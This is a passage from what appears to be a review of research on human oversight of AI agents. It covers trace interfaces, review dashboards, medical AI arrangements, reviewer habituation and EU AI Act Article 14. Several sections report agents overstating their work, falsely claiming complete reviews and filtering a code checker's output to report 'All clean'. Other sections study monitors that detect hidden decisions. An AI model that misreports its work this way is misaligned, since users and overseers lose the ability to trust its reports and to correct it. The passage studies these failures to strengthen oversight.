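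More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85, 95% interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary trace, they were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so they could have used their doubt to decide which answers to check again. This difference disappeared with the new interface. The comparison rests on only 11 missed errors in each condition, so it needs a larger study.

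The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the displays by hand and based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met still got a green tick. An automatic version could add its own mistakes.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest. Nine of the 12 checked things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. All 12 thought the agent had not been thorough enough in at least one task, but a list of facts it found can't show whether it missed a better source. Many participants redid the task in a browser. This may have reduced differences in the results, and people would probably check everyday tasks less carefully.

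### How reliable agents' own reports are

Many users read only the agent's final report, which is often wrong about what the agent did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

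In a separate set of 339 such claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The agent had often done real work, but claimed more than the work established:

- One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to a different branch from the one the user's pull request used.
- Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version.
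- A third reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that only showed the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to correct a claim. These cases all came to light because a user objected, so false reports that nobody noticed are missing. Larger counts have the same limitation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate reporting in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. That share had grown over time, even though such episodes had become less common overall.

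Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues avoided this problem in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) by using tasks in which software could count the unfinished work. They asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's input limit. An agent got credit for a file if it saw even one line unique to that file.

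In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. What it then told the user varied:

| Report after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

False claims of a complete review also hid defects from users. Agents that made these claims missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their users at least knew that work remained.

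The researchers made the five review tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates of false claims are therefore probably higher than in everyday work. Even so, an agent's statement that it has checked everything is weak evidence that it has.

### What links to files, tests and screenshots add

An agent's summary can help a user find their way around the work, but it isn't proof of its own accuracy. Records the software made as the agent worked, such as the commands, their output and the changed files, are better evidence. The summary should link to these records, as in Waypoint, which prompts the agent to record evidence for each acceptance criterion.

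Links mainly save time, and they make it more likely that a person will check at all. But each kind of evidence supports only certain claims:

| Linked evidence | What it can confirm | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed file | What the agent wrote | Whether the code works, or has reached the right place |
| Test result | That the tested behaviour worked | Cases the test didn't cover |
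| Screenshot | What a page showed at that moment | Anything further down the page, or on pages the agent never opened |
| Command output | What ran and what it returned | Whether the agent removed part of the output |

In the "deployed and healthy" case, a link to the health check would have falsely reassured the user unless it showed which version had been tested. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that a report name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In another of their cases, an agent tested a software plugin with a simulated connection and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it still froze. A better report would have given the test result and said that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues did not test whether reports like this lead to better decisions.

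*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that builds such links automatically. The tool copies the agent's messages, commands and results as the agent works. A model then groups them and connects each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and work backwards instead of reading the session from the beginning.

In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to an existing software library. Its final message reported one passing test run, but the session contained two. The first tested the main function, and the second tested a later fix for missing locations. The links showed which run supported which part of the code.

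The model can link the wrong things, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available and treat the links only as an aid. They present two worked examples but no user study. In the third study of Magentic-UI, even links that researchers had made by hand did not help people catch more errors, which suggests caution here.

Software can also check the claims before the user reads them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, given only a simple instruction to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. A warning next to a specific claim may be more useful than a row of ticks because it shows the reader where to look. Nobody has tested its effect on users yet.

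### Choices that the user never heard about

A report can be accurate and still leave out a decision that the user would have wanted to make. For example, an agent analysing survey data might drop every incomplete response and not mention it. A detector that looks for false claims would miss this omission.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether a second model, called a monitor, can find such choices and point to the evidence. It covers software work and has three parts with 100 examples each:

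- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from the description of a program but leaves the program as it was. The monitor has to find important behaviour that the description no longer mentions, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** keeps the description and makes five changes to the program. One change might count an answer as correct if it is similar to the expected one, where the description requires an exact match. The program's existing tests still pass, so the monitor can't rely on them.
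- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions and cuts each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection without seeing it.

The researchers tested eight models, first with the original files or session records and then with an "evidence graph". This is a map, built by fixed rules without a language model, that groups related pieces of evidence and keeps links to their sources. The scores run from 0 to 1:

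| Test | What the score measures | Original records | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Missing requirements found, with a penalty for wrong findings | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Changes explained correctly | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Match with the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest, and the scores are not simple success rates. In SilentSwap, for example, a monitor gets full credit for explaining all five changes, half credit for four and none for three. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low, so they could probably do better with more computation.

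The evidence graph helped most models, but on all three tests, the monitor already had the right evidence in most of the remaining failures. This was true of every failure the researchers examined in FeedbackTrace. People in the third Magentic-UI study had a similar difficulty. The display took them to the evidence, but they still had to recognise what was wrong with it.

Monitors also raise false alarms. In a separate test with three of the models, half of the sessions contained a decision that the user should have heard about. With the evidence graph, GLM-5.3, which raised the fewest false alarms on real sessions, flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without one. At those rates, if only 10 of every 100 sessions contained such a decision, it would flag about five of them and about 14 of the other 90.

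Sun and colleagues also added the graph and instructions to review its own work to Codex, then tested it on five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, Codex had to verify a connection to an outside service. Without the review, it reported that all four checks had passed. With the review, it found that the checks had reused a stored response and told the user that the live connection had not been tested.

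Another task asked for the best settings for a classifier but didn't define "best". With one setting, the classifier was right in 70% of cases and found every target item. With the other, it was right in 80% but found only a third of the target items. Without the review, Codex chose the second setting and explained its assumption afterwards, whereas with the review it asked the user before choosing. The researchers picked all five tasks because each contained a known problem, and they ran each task only once per condition, so the cases don't show how often the review would help or needlessly interrupt users.

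## Supervising several agents and deciding in groups

In the second trace study of Magentic-UI, people took between six and nine minutes on average to check one finished task. Someone who runs several agents has to repeat this check while other agents wait for answers. A team can share the work, but its members then need to know whose decision counts.

### How many agents one person can review

Suppose ten agents each need three minutes of review every 20 minutes. Together they create 30 minutes of work in every 20-minute period, more than one person can do. If each agent needs a review every T minutes, a review takes r minutes, and the person needs s minutes to remember where that agent had got to, the largest number of agents one person can keep up with is

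$$n = \frac{T}{r+s}$$

rounded down. With no switching time, the limit in this example is six agents. If switching takes one minute, it falls to five.

Going over the limit has different effects depending on how the agents and the person respond:

- **The agents wait.** The person finishes a review every three minutes, so each of the ten agents gets one every 30 minutes. It works for 17 minutes, waits for ten and spends three under review. Seven agents would already keep the person fully busy, so the other three add nothing to the output.
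- **The agents carry on.** The backlog grows by ten minutes in every 20. After an eight-hour day, the person has four hours of work left to review.
- **The person hurries.** Cutting each review to two minutes clears the queue, but mistakes are then easier to miss.

Requests also overlap even when the number of agents is below the limit. If six agents each need attention 15% of the time, at random, then when one asks for a review, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the other five needs attention too. With three agents, the chance is 28%.

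For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation who often run several coding agents at once. Most ran between two and four, and eight usually ran three. One had delegated small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions, which suggests that the limit depends on how much attention each task needs.

### Queues, signals and summaries

Magentic-UI puts a red dot on each session that needs input, so its list of sessions works as a simple queue. Mozannar and colleagues regard people's ability to oversee many agents as the main limit on running them in parallel.

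Five of the 12 participants in the study said they would want to use the system to run tasks in the background. One of the five said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeated the purpose, but was also uneasy about an unpredictable process acting on their behalf. Five participants found the red dot clear and two found it confusing, with one participant counted in both groups. The dot shows that an agent needs input, but not whether it has a quick question or needs approval for a payment. A short label such as "Approve $40 payment" would let the user decide which session to open first.

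Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed arranged their windows to see every session at a glance, but the windows were then often too small to show much detail. The developers responded to four signals: an agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking unexpectedly long. They most often missed questions and errors, even though these stop an agent from making progress. It therefore makes sense for a queue to put blocked agents above finished ones, unless a finished result is urgent.

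People also need help when they return to a task. Four of Magentic-UI's participants found it easy to understand what had happened while they were away, and one credited the summaries. Two found it difficult, and two suggested a display summarising the current state of every task. One developer in the *ParallelPilot* interviews "couldn't even remember" what they had told an agent in another session. A useful summary would therefore start with the user's last instruction, then list what has changed since and what the agent is waiting for.

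Signals and summaries direct a person's attention to the right place, but the person may still approve something harmful. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had explicitly warned them.

### A dashboard for coding agents

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help developers manage several coding agents. Before work starts, it suggests doing tasks in sequence if they depend on each other or change the same file. During the work, a dashboard sorts task cards into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A card is blue while its agent is running, blinks yellow when the agent needs attention, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. A yellow card also shows the agent's question, and one click opens the session where the developer can answer it.

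The tool keeps records at three levels of detail: a brief progress summary, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the complete log. The developer can start with the summary and open the others when something looks wrong.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on two small apps with six tickets (requested changes) per app. They had 20 minutes for each app and used ParallelPilot for only one.

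| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (out of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

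Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, but the differences in the last two rows of the table are not statistically significant. The developers noticed problems sooner but did not feel better able to correct them. One of the two developers who did not prefer ParallelPilot worried about giving up control and about "not thinking as hard".

The tasks did not require anyone to review code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code, which is much less demanding than a review. In the formula above, the dashboard probably reduced the switching time s, but the experiment left out most of the review time r. In a real project, finishing tickets 63% faster could only lengthen the queue of code to review.

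Some of the benefit may also come from planning advice that developers could follow without the tool. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what it had taught them when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file.

### How OrchVis shows goals and conflicts

A person supervising agents through a dashboard with one card per agent can miss a problem that involves two of them. One agent may book a flight that lands at 8 p.m. while another buys tickets for a show that starts at 7:30 that evening, so both complete their tasks but the traveler arrives after the show has started.

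*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a display organised around goals instead of agents. A goal is a state the user wants, such as having a confirmed ticket to San Francisco for under $400. Searching for flights and applying a coupon are tasks that may achieve it.

The user first describes the trip, and a lead agent divides it into goals such as flight, hotel and itinerary. The user can edit these before work begins. The lead agent then assigns the work to specialised agents, but the screen hides these assignments unless the user opens them. As results come in, a verifier checks each goal against its conditions. It reports whether the agents have achieved the goal and calculates a score:

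$$S = \frac{\text{hard conditions met}}{\text{all hard conditions}} + \lambda\,\frac{\text{soft conditions met}}{\text{all soft conditions}}$$

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count.

If two goals conflict, the interface highlights both and opens a two-layer panel. The upper layer shows the goals, and the lower one shows which agents and actions caused the conflict. The panel also suggests repairs and predicts their effects on progress, risk and cost. OrchVis pauses only the affected work, so in the flight example the hotel search could continue while the user decides.

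The score could mislead a user who compares plans by it. Suppose a trip has four requirements and two preferences, and λ is 0.5. A plan that meets every requirement but neither preference scores 1.0, while one that breaks a requirement but satisfies both preferences scores 1.25. The display should therefore make a broken requirement more prominent than the score.

Zhou reports no evaluation of OrchVis and leaves benchmark tests and user studies to future work. It is therefore unknown whether people would notice conflicts sooner or choose better repairs with this display. The design also depends on the lead agent and the verifier to detect conflicts. If they miss one, the user sees a list of achieved goals and has little reason to open the lower layer.

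### How involvement changes during a long task

The right amount of contact between a person and an agent changes as the work goes on. *Human-AI Coordination Zones* (2026) offers designers a vocabulary for this, based on an analysis of 60 commercial AI applications. It has three dimensions:

- **Salience** is how prominently the interface presents the AI.
- **Involvement** is what the user can do to engage with it.
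- **Activity** is what the AI actually does, whether or not the user sees it.

The framework distinguishes four zones: done-with-me, done-for-me, done-under-me and done-without-me. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* (2026), an Amazon Science article that uses the same terms, explains the first three. Done-with-me means frequent back-and-forth, as when a person and an AI write a complex document together. In done-for-me, the user starts the task and reviews the result. Done-under-me covers help the user may not notice, such as predictive text.

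A coordination curve shows how involvement and salience rise and fall during a task. For an agent that spends a morning researching a company's competitors, it might follow this pattern:

| Time | AI activity | Human involvement | AI salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Asks which competitors and markets matter | High: the user sets the scope | High: a conversation |
| 9:15 | Reads several hundred web pages | Very low: the user does other work | Low: a status line |
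| 10:30 | Asks to buy a $300 market report | High for two minutes: the user decides | High: a notification |
| 10:32 | Compares prices and writes a draft | Very low | Low |
| 12:00 | Presents the draft and its sources | High: the user checks and corrects it | High: the draft and a summary |

The AI is busiest when the user sees the least of its work. The Amazon article calls these stretches valleys and says they need careful design for notifications, approvals, monitoring and auditing. If the agent bought the $300 report at 10:30 without asking, the curve would still be low. With several agents, the peaks also add up. Five such tasks started at 9:00 would all need a review at noon, so a user might do better to start them half an hour apart.

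The Amazon article also describes a prototype that adjusts its salience automatically. A monitoring agent estimates how complex and risky the task is and how comfortable the user seems. When trust seems low, it adds explanations and approval steps, then removes them when trust recovers. The user can override these changes.

In early tests, one participant felt "visually fatigued" by the amount of communication, while another appreciated the suggestions about what to ask next. A third wanted to see the agent's plan but found the high setting "too annoying because I had to approve everything". Several participants didn't notice the adjustments until someone pointed them out. According to the article, this suggests that the adjustments can feel seamless. However, people who don't notice that an approval step has disappeared may think the agent still needs their permission.

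These comments are about the prototype, and the article gives no figures for errors or catch rates. The abstract of *Human-AI Coordination Zones* presents the framework as a tool for designing, evaluating and discussing products, and mentions no user tests. The framework may help a team describe a design problem, but it can't establish how much involvement is enough.

### Bringing AI into a team's decision

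Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rose (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which AI agents worked with simulated human collaborators. Adding relevant collaborators could lower performance if the team had no structure for coordinating. The effect may differ with real people, who might organise themselves better or worse than simulated ones.

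Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), compared ways of bringing AI into medical diagnosis. Their four studies covered 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judging endoscopy videos. They compared five arrangements:

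- A person decides alone.
- The AI decides alone.
- A person sees the AI's advice together with the case.
- A person answers first, then sees the advice and makes a final decision.
- A person answers, and the software compares the answer with the AI's without showing the advice. If the two agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person's independent answer decides.

The paper calls the last arrangement "displacement", because the AI no longer advises anyone directly. The percentages below are shares of correct diagnoses.

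| Arrangement | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice shown with the case | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Own answer first, then advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person if the AI disagrees | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The second-person arrangement did best in three of the four studies, but Cabitza and colleagues only simulated it. They picked one participant's first answer at random and, if the AI disagreed, replaced it with another participant's first answer. Participants did not discuss cases, and second readers did not know that a case was disputed. In a hospital, a doctor who received only disputed cases would soon realise this and might read them differently.

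If H is the accuracy of each person, A is the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are independent, this arrangement is right with probability

$$HA + (1-H)AH + H(1-A)H$$

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. In the third, the AI is wrong and both people are right. With the MRI figures of 76% and 80%, the result is 87%, which matches the simulation.

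Most of this gain comes from combining independent opinions, which people can also do without AI. On the same assumptions, a majority vote of three radiologists would be right 85% of the time. The AI mainly saves work. The arrangement needs about 1.3 human readings per scan, whereas three radiologists would need about 2.4, even if the third read only the scans on which the first two disagreed.

The formula is too optimistic when everyone struggles with the same cases. For endoscopy, Cabitza and colleagues predicted 89% and got 85%, possibly because of shared errors. Low individual accuracy is another limit. For ECGs, people working alone were right only 54% of the time, so a second opinion added little and the arrangement did worse than the AI alone.

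Showing the advice with the case worked much better for ECGs, but the comparison is uncertain because different people used the two arrangements with advice. The 54% baseline covers only those who answered first, so the 82% group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with.

Cabitza and colleagues report that the second-person arrangement was significantly better than all the others for MRI and endoscopy. However, they based its margin of error on the number of simulation runs, so more runs would shrink the margin without adding any doctors or scans. The lead of 87% over 84% for MRI, with 14 radiologists, is therefore less certain than the paper suggests. The results are still a good reason to try the arrangement with real teams, especially where each doctor is fairly accurate and a second reading is affordable.

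### Who can approve and who can override

When several people supervise one agent, the rule for combining their answers matters as much as how carefully each person reads. Suppose three people each stop half of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuse a tenth of the harmless ones, independently of each other:

| An action goes ahead if | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
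| Any one person approves | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| At least two approve | 50% | 2.8% |
| All three approve | 87.5% | 27.1% |

A shared inbox in which any of three people can press "Allow" gives weaker protection than one careful reviewer. Requiring all three to approve is much safer in theory, but each person may check less closely because two others are also checking, and the agent has to wait for the slowest reviewer. Unanimous approval therefore suits rare, serious actions.

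Overrides need a different rule. Pausing an agent usually causes little disruption, so a team can let any member do it. Resuming the work or reversing a decision should normally fall to one named person. Otherwise, two colleagues could unknowingly keep reversing each other's instructions. The interface should also show who gave the current instruction, because an agent can't follow two contradictory ones.

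In the second-person arrangement, the second doctor has the final say and can overrule the first without the first finding out. Cabitza and colleagues chose this version for its simplicity. They suggest that a hospital could instead send the second doctor's findings back to the first or let the two discuss the case. This would give the first doctor a chance to object and help them learn from mistakes.

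A group can also use AI to write a shared position. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Participants write their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and the participants rank them. They then criticise the winning draft, the model writes revised versions, and the participants rank those.

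The AI writes the statements, but the participants' rankings decide which one wins. No single participant can veto the result. The winning statement is presented as the view of the whole group, including anyone who ranked it last. Publishing the final rankings and remaining objections with it would show how much the participants agreed.

Other team decisions need a similar record. If a hospital stores only "no fracture", a later reader can't tell whether everyone agreed. A fuller entry would record that the first doctor saw a fracture, the AI and the second doctor did not, and the second doctor's answer settled the case. It would also include each person's reasons and whether they had seen the others' views before answering, since three independent answers are stronger evidence than one answer that two colleagues copied.

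*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) proposes that AI should connect the work of a research team's members, point out conflicts, and send important claims to the whole team before anyone relies on them. Participants in the sprint, who had worked with Claude, had asked for better ways to share context and bring their separate sessions together. Under the proposal, everyone could see the assumptions, the evidence and who accepted each claim, which a shared final document would leave out. But each claim takes up several people's time, so the team also has to decide which claims are important enough to send.

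## Skill, responsibility and legal duties in oversight

A team can give one person the final say, but that person also needs the knowledge, time and authority to use it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power.** The person has the means to intervene.
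- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person is in charge of their own actions and not, for example, exhausted.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person is motivated to do the job properly.

An override button provides only the first. The other three depend on training, workload and the employer as well as the interface, and may change over months of use.

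### How agents may weaken their overseers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate work have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and learn the task. Their skills fade, and beginners may never acquire them. Agents also produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can review them, so users rely on shortcuts such as trusting fluent text.

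Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge products partly by how users respond. If a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, training could favour confidently worded summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user's review worse. They present this loop as a possibility, not an observation. It also depends on the training signal, since training would reinforce persuasive summaries less if the developer rewarded a coding agent only for passing tests.

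For skill loss itself, the paper relies on research from other settings. Three of the original studies show how indirect this evidence is:

- Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at several centres who had used AI in colonoscopies. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study for "deskilling" and reduced vigilance. It concerns a real professional skill, but it was observational, so something other than AI could have contributed to the decline.
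- Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Less mental activity during a task that a tool partly does is unsurprising, and it isn't a measure of lasting ability.
- Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation leaves operators "out of the loop". This is mainly a loss of awareness of the current situation, which can happen within a single shift.

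None of the three tested whether people catch fewer errors after supervising AI agents for months. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect on people who supervise agents is unknown.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it does not establish whether people will manage it. They reject a second objection, that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that current rules still require oversight and that agents working for people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

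### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined what happens as people gain experience with agents' work. They analysed 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months, of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such requests.

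| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. When the researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change.

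Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.556). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less even if they read just as carefully.

Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in agents' code. But each reviewer gains experience over time, so the effects of experience and time are hard to separate. Some reviewers may also have written the agents' instructions and become better at it, in which case the code they reviewed would have improved with their experience.

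The other check compared agents' code with people's code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved agents' requests about 10 percentage points more often. Reviewers had therefore not simply become more lenient overall. However, better agents would produce the same pattern, and all four main agents received updates that year.

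The median wait between a request and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This probably reflects longer queues, and the wait doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. Independent experts could settle the question by checking a sample of early and late approvals for defects.

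### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies but test none of them. The evidence for the main ones comes from elsewhere:

| Remedy | Existing evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Experiments on AI advice, with mixed results | Months of work with agents |
| Regular practice without AI | Arguments for it, but no trial that the paper describes | Whether it preserves the ability to catch agents' errors |
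| Planting known errors | Research on airport baggage screening, and Anthropic's single test of permission prompts | Whether regular use makes reviewers of agents more careful |
| Tracking review times and approval rates | Logs such as those Yu and colleagues used | Whether a change reflects less care or better agents |
| Breaks and rotation | Vigilance research | The right schedule for supervising agents |

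Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced overreliance in Buçinca's experiment but not in every later test. Before opening an agent's code, a reviewer could write down which files should change and which test would show that the change works. This would also leave a record of what the reviewer knew beforehand. But it takes time, and someone who has lost the relevant skill may write down a poor answer.

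Practice addresses that loss more directly. For example, an organisation could have each developer fix one bug a week without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also want to prevent organisations from losing everyone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. No trial shows how much practice is enough, and practice at writing code may not preserve the separate skill of reviewing it.

Measuring oversight is important because people judge their own performance poorly. Felder and colleagues cite one study in which experienced developers took longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster, and another in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but rated it more secure. Self-monitoring training, another of the proposed remedies, may therefore not be enough on its own.

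Planted errors give the most direct measurement of how often reviewers catch mistakes, because the organisation knows the right answer. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake threats into X-rays of real luggage. But measuring one person's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it still runs from 50% to 70%. At one planted error per working day, 100 would take about five months, during which the reviewer's skill could change. An organisation could get a useful average for a whole team much sooner.

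The planted errors should also be about as rare and as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate how well people do. And the software has to remove them before they cause damage.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate staff. Reviewers who know they are judged on their refusal rate may refuse good work to look careful.

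### Overseeing an AI grading system

Motivation gets less attention than skill in most of this research. Faas and colleagues studied it in four workshops on an AI system that graded student tests. The participants were six computer science students and six psychology researchers, all with grading experience. Each group of three met twice, for two hours each time.

In the first session, participants received 82 student answers on paper, with points assigned by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

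Most participants started by regrading every answer and comparing their points with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and one said that the layout made them revert to "old habits of grading exams". On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full points, or students who would fail because of the AI's grading. One participant who looked for unfair fails had a better experience than the others because the work seemed to matter. Another looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away.

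In the second session, the groups designed their ideal interface on paper. The researchers identified four needs in the discussions and designs:

- **Understanding the role.** Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for single tests, so that overseers would not grade everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.
- **Understanding the AI.** Designs included confidence scores, a general grading policy, and highlights on the parts of an answer that had decided its grade.
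- **Contributing something meaningful.** Participants wanted to add encouraging comments for students, or to start with the answers on which the AI was least confident.
- **Contact with others.** One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with other tutors. Another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

Faas and colleagues turned these needs into design considerations by comparing them with SMART, a psychological model that describes good work as stimulating, mastery-building, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They placed the two needs for understanding under mastery, together with feedback on the effects of an intervention. They placed meaningful work under stimulation, alongside variety in the skills people use. Contact became three considerations, covering relationships with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI. The researchers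 used the groups' sorting tools as an example of autonomy over how to work, which they paired with autonomy over when to work. The tolerable part of the model includes avoiding an overload of responsibilities. The researchers offer the resulting 12 considerations as points for reflection rather than rules.

Nobody used the paper designs to check grades, so the study can't show whether they would help people catch more errors. Some might lead people to catch fewer. Starting with the AI's least confident grades, for example, leaves less time for answers it graded wrongly with high confidence. Faas and colleagues note that a human-like AI may increase bias. Leaving out the accept button may stop needless grading, but the records may not show which answers a person read.

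### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, including evaluating learning outcomes, so a real version of the grading system would probably count as high-risk. A general coding agent does not become high-risk just because it can act by itself.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must let overseers do five things, as appropriate and proportionate. The article gives the stop button as an example, but the other controls below are only suggestions for how a designer could support each duty.

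| The overseer must be able to | Possible control | How it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Accuracy for each type of case, with alerts for unusual ones | A good average hides the cases where the system is weak |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output | A field for the person's own answer, and feedback on planted errors | People stop noticing a permanent warning |
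| Interpret the output correctly | A plain statement of the consequence, linked to the original records | People treat the link itself as proof |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A manual route, an editable result and an undo function | Refusing takes much more work than accepting |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button with a list of completed steps | The work stops halfway, for example after half the staff have received their pay |

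The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, and someone who is aware of it can still accept a wrong answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce.

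Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, amended the Act. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

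- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but softened a separate duty on staff knowledge. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now have to take measures to support its development.

### When a button is not enough

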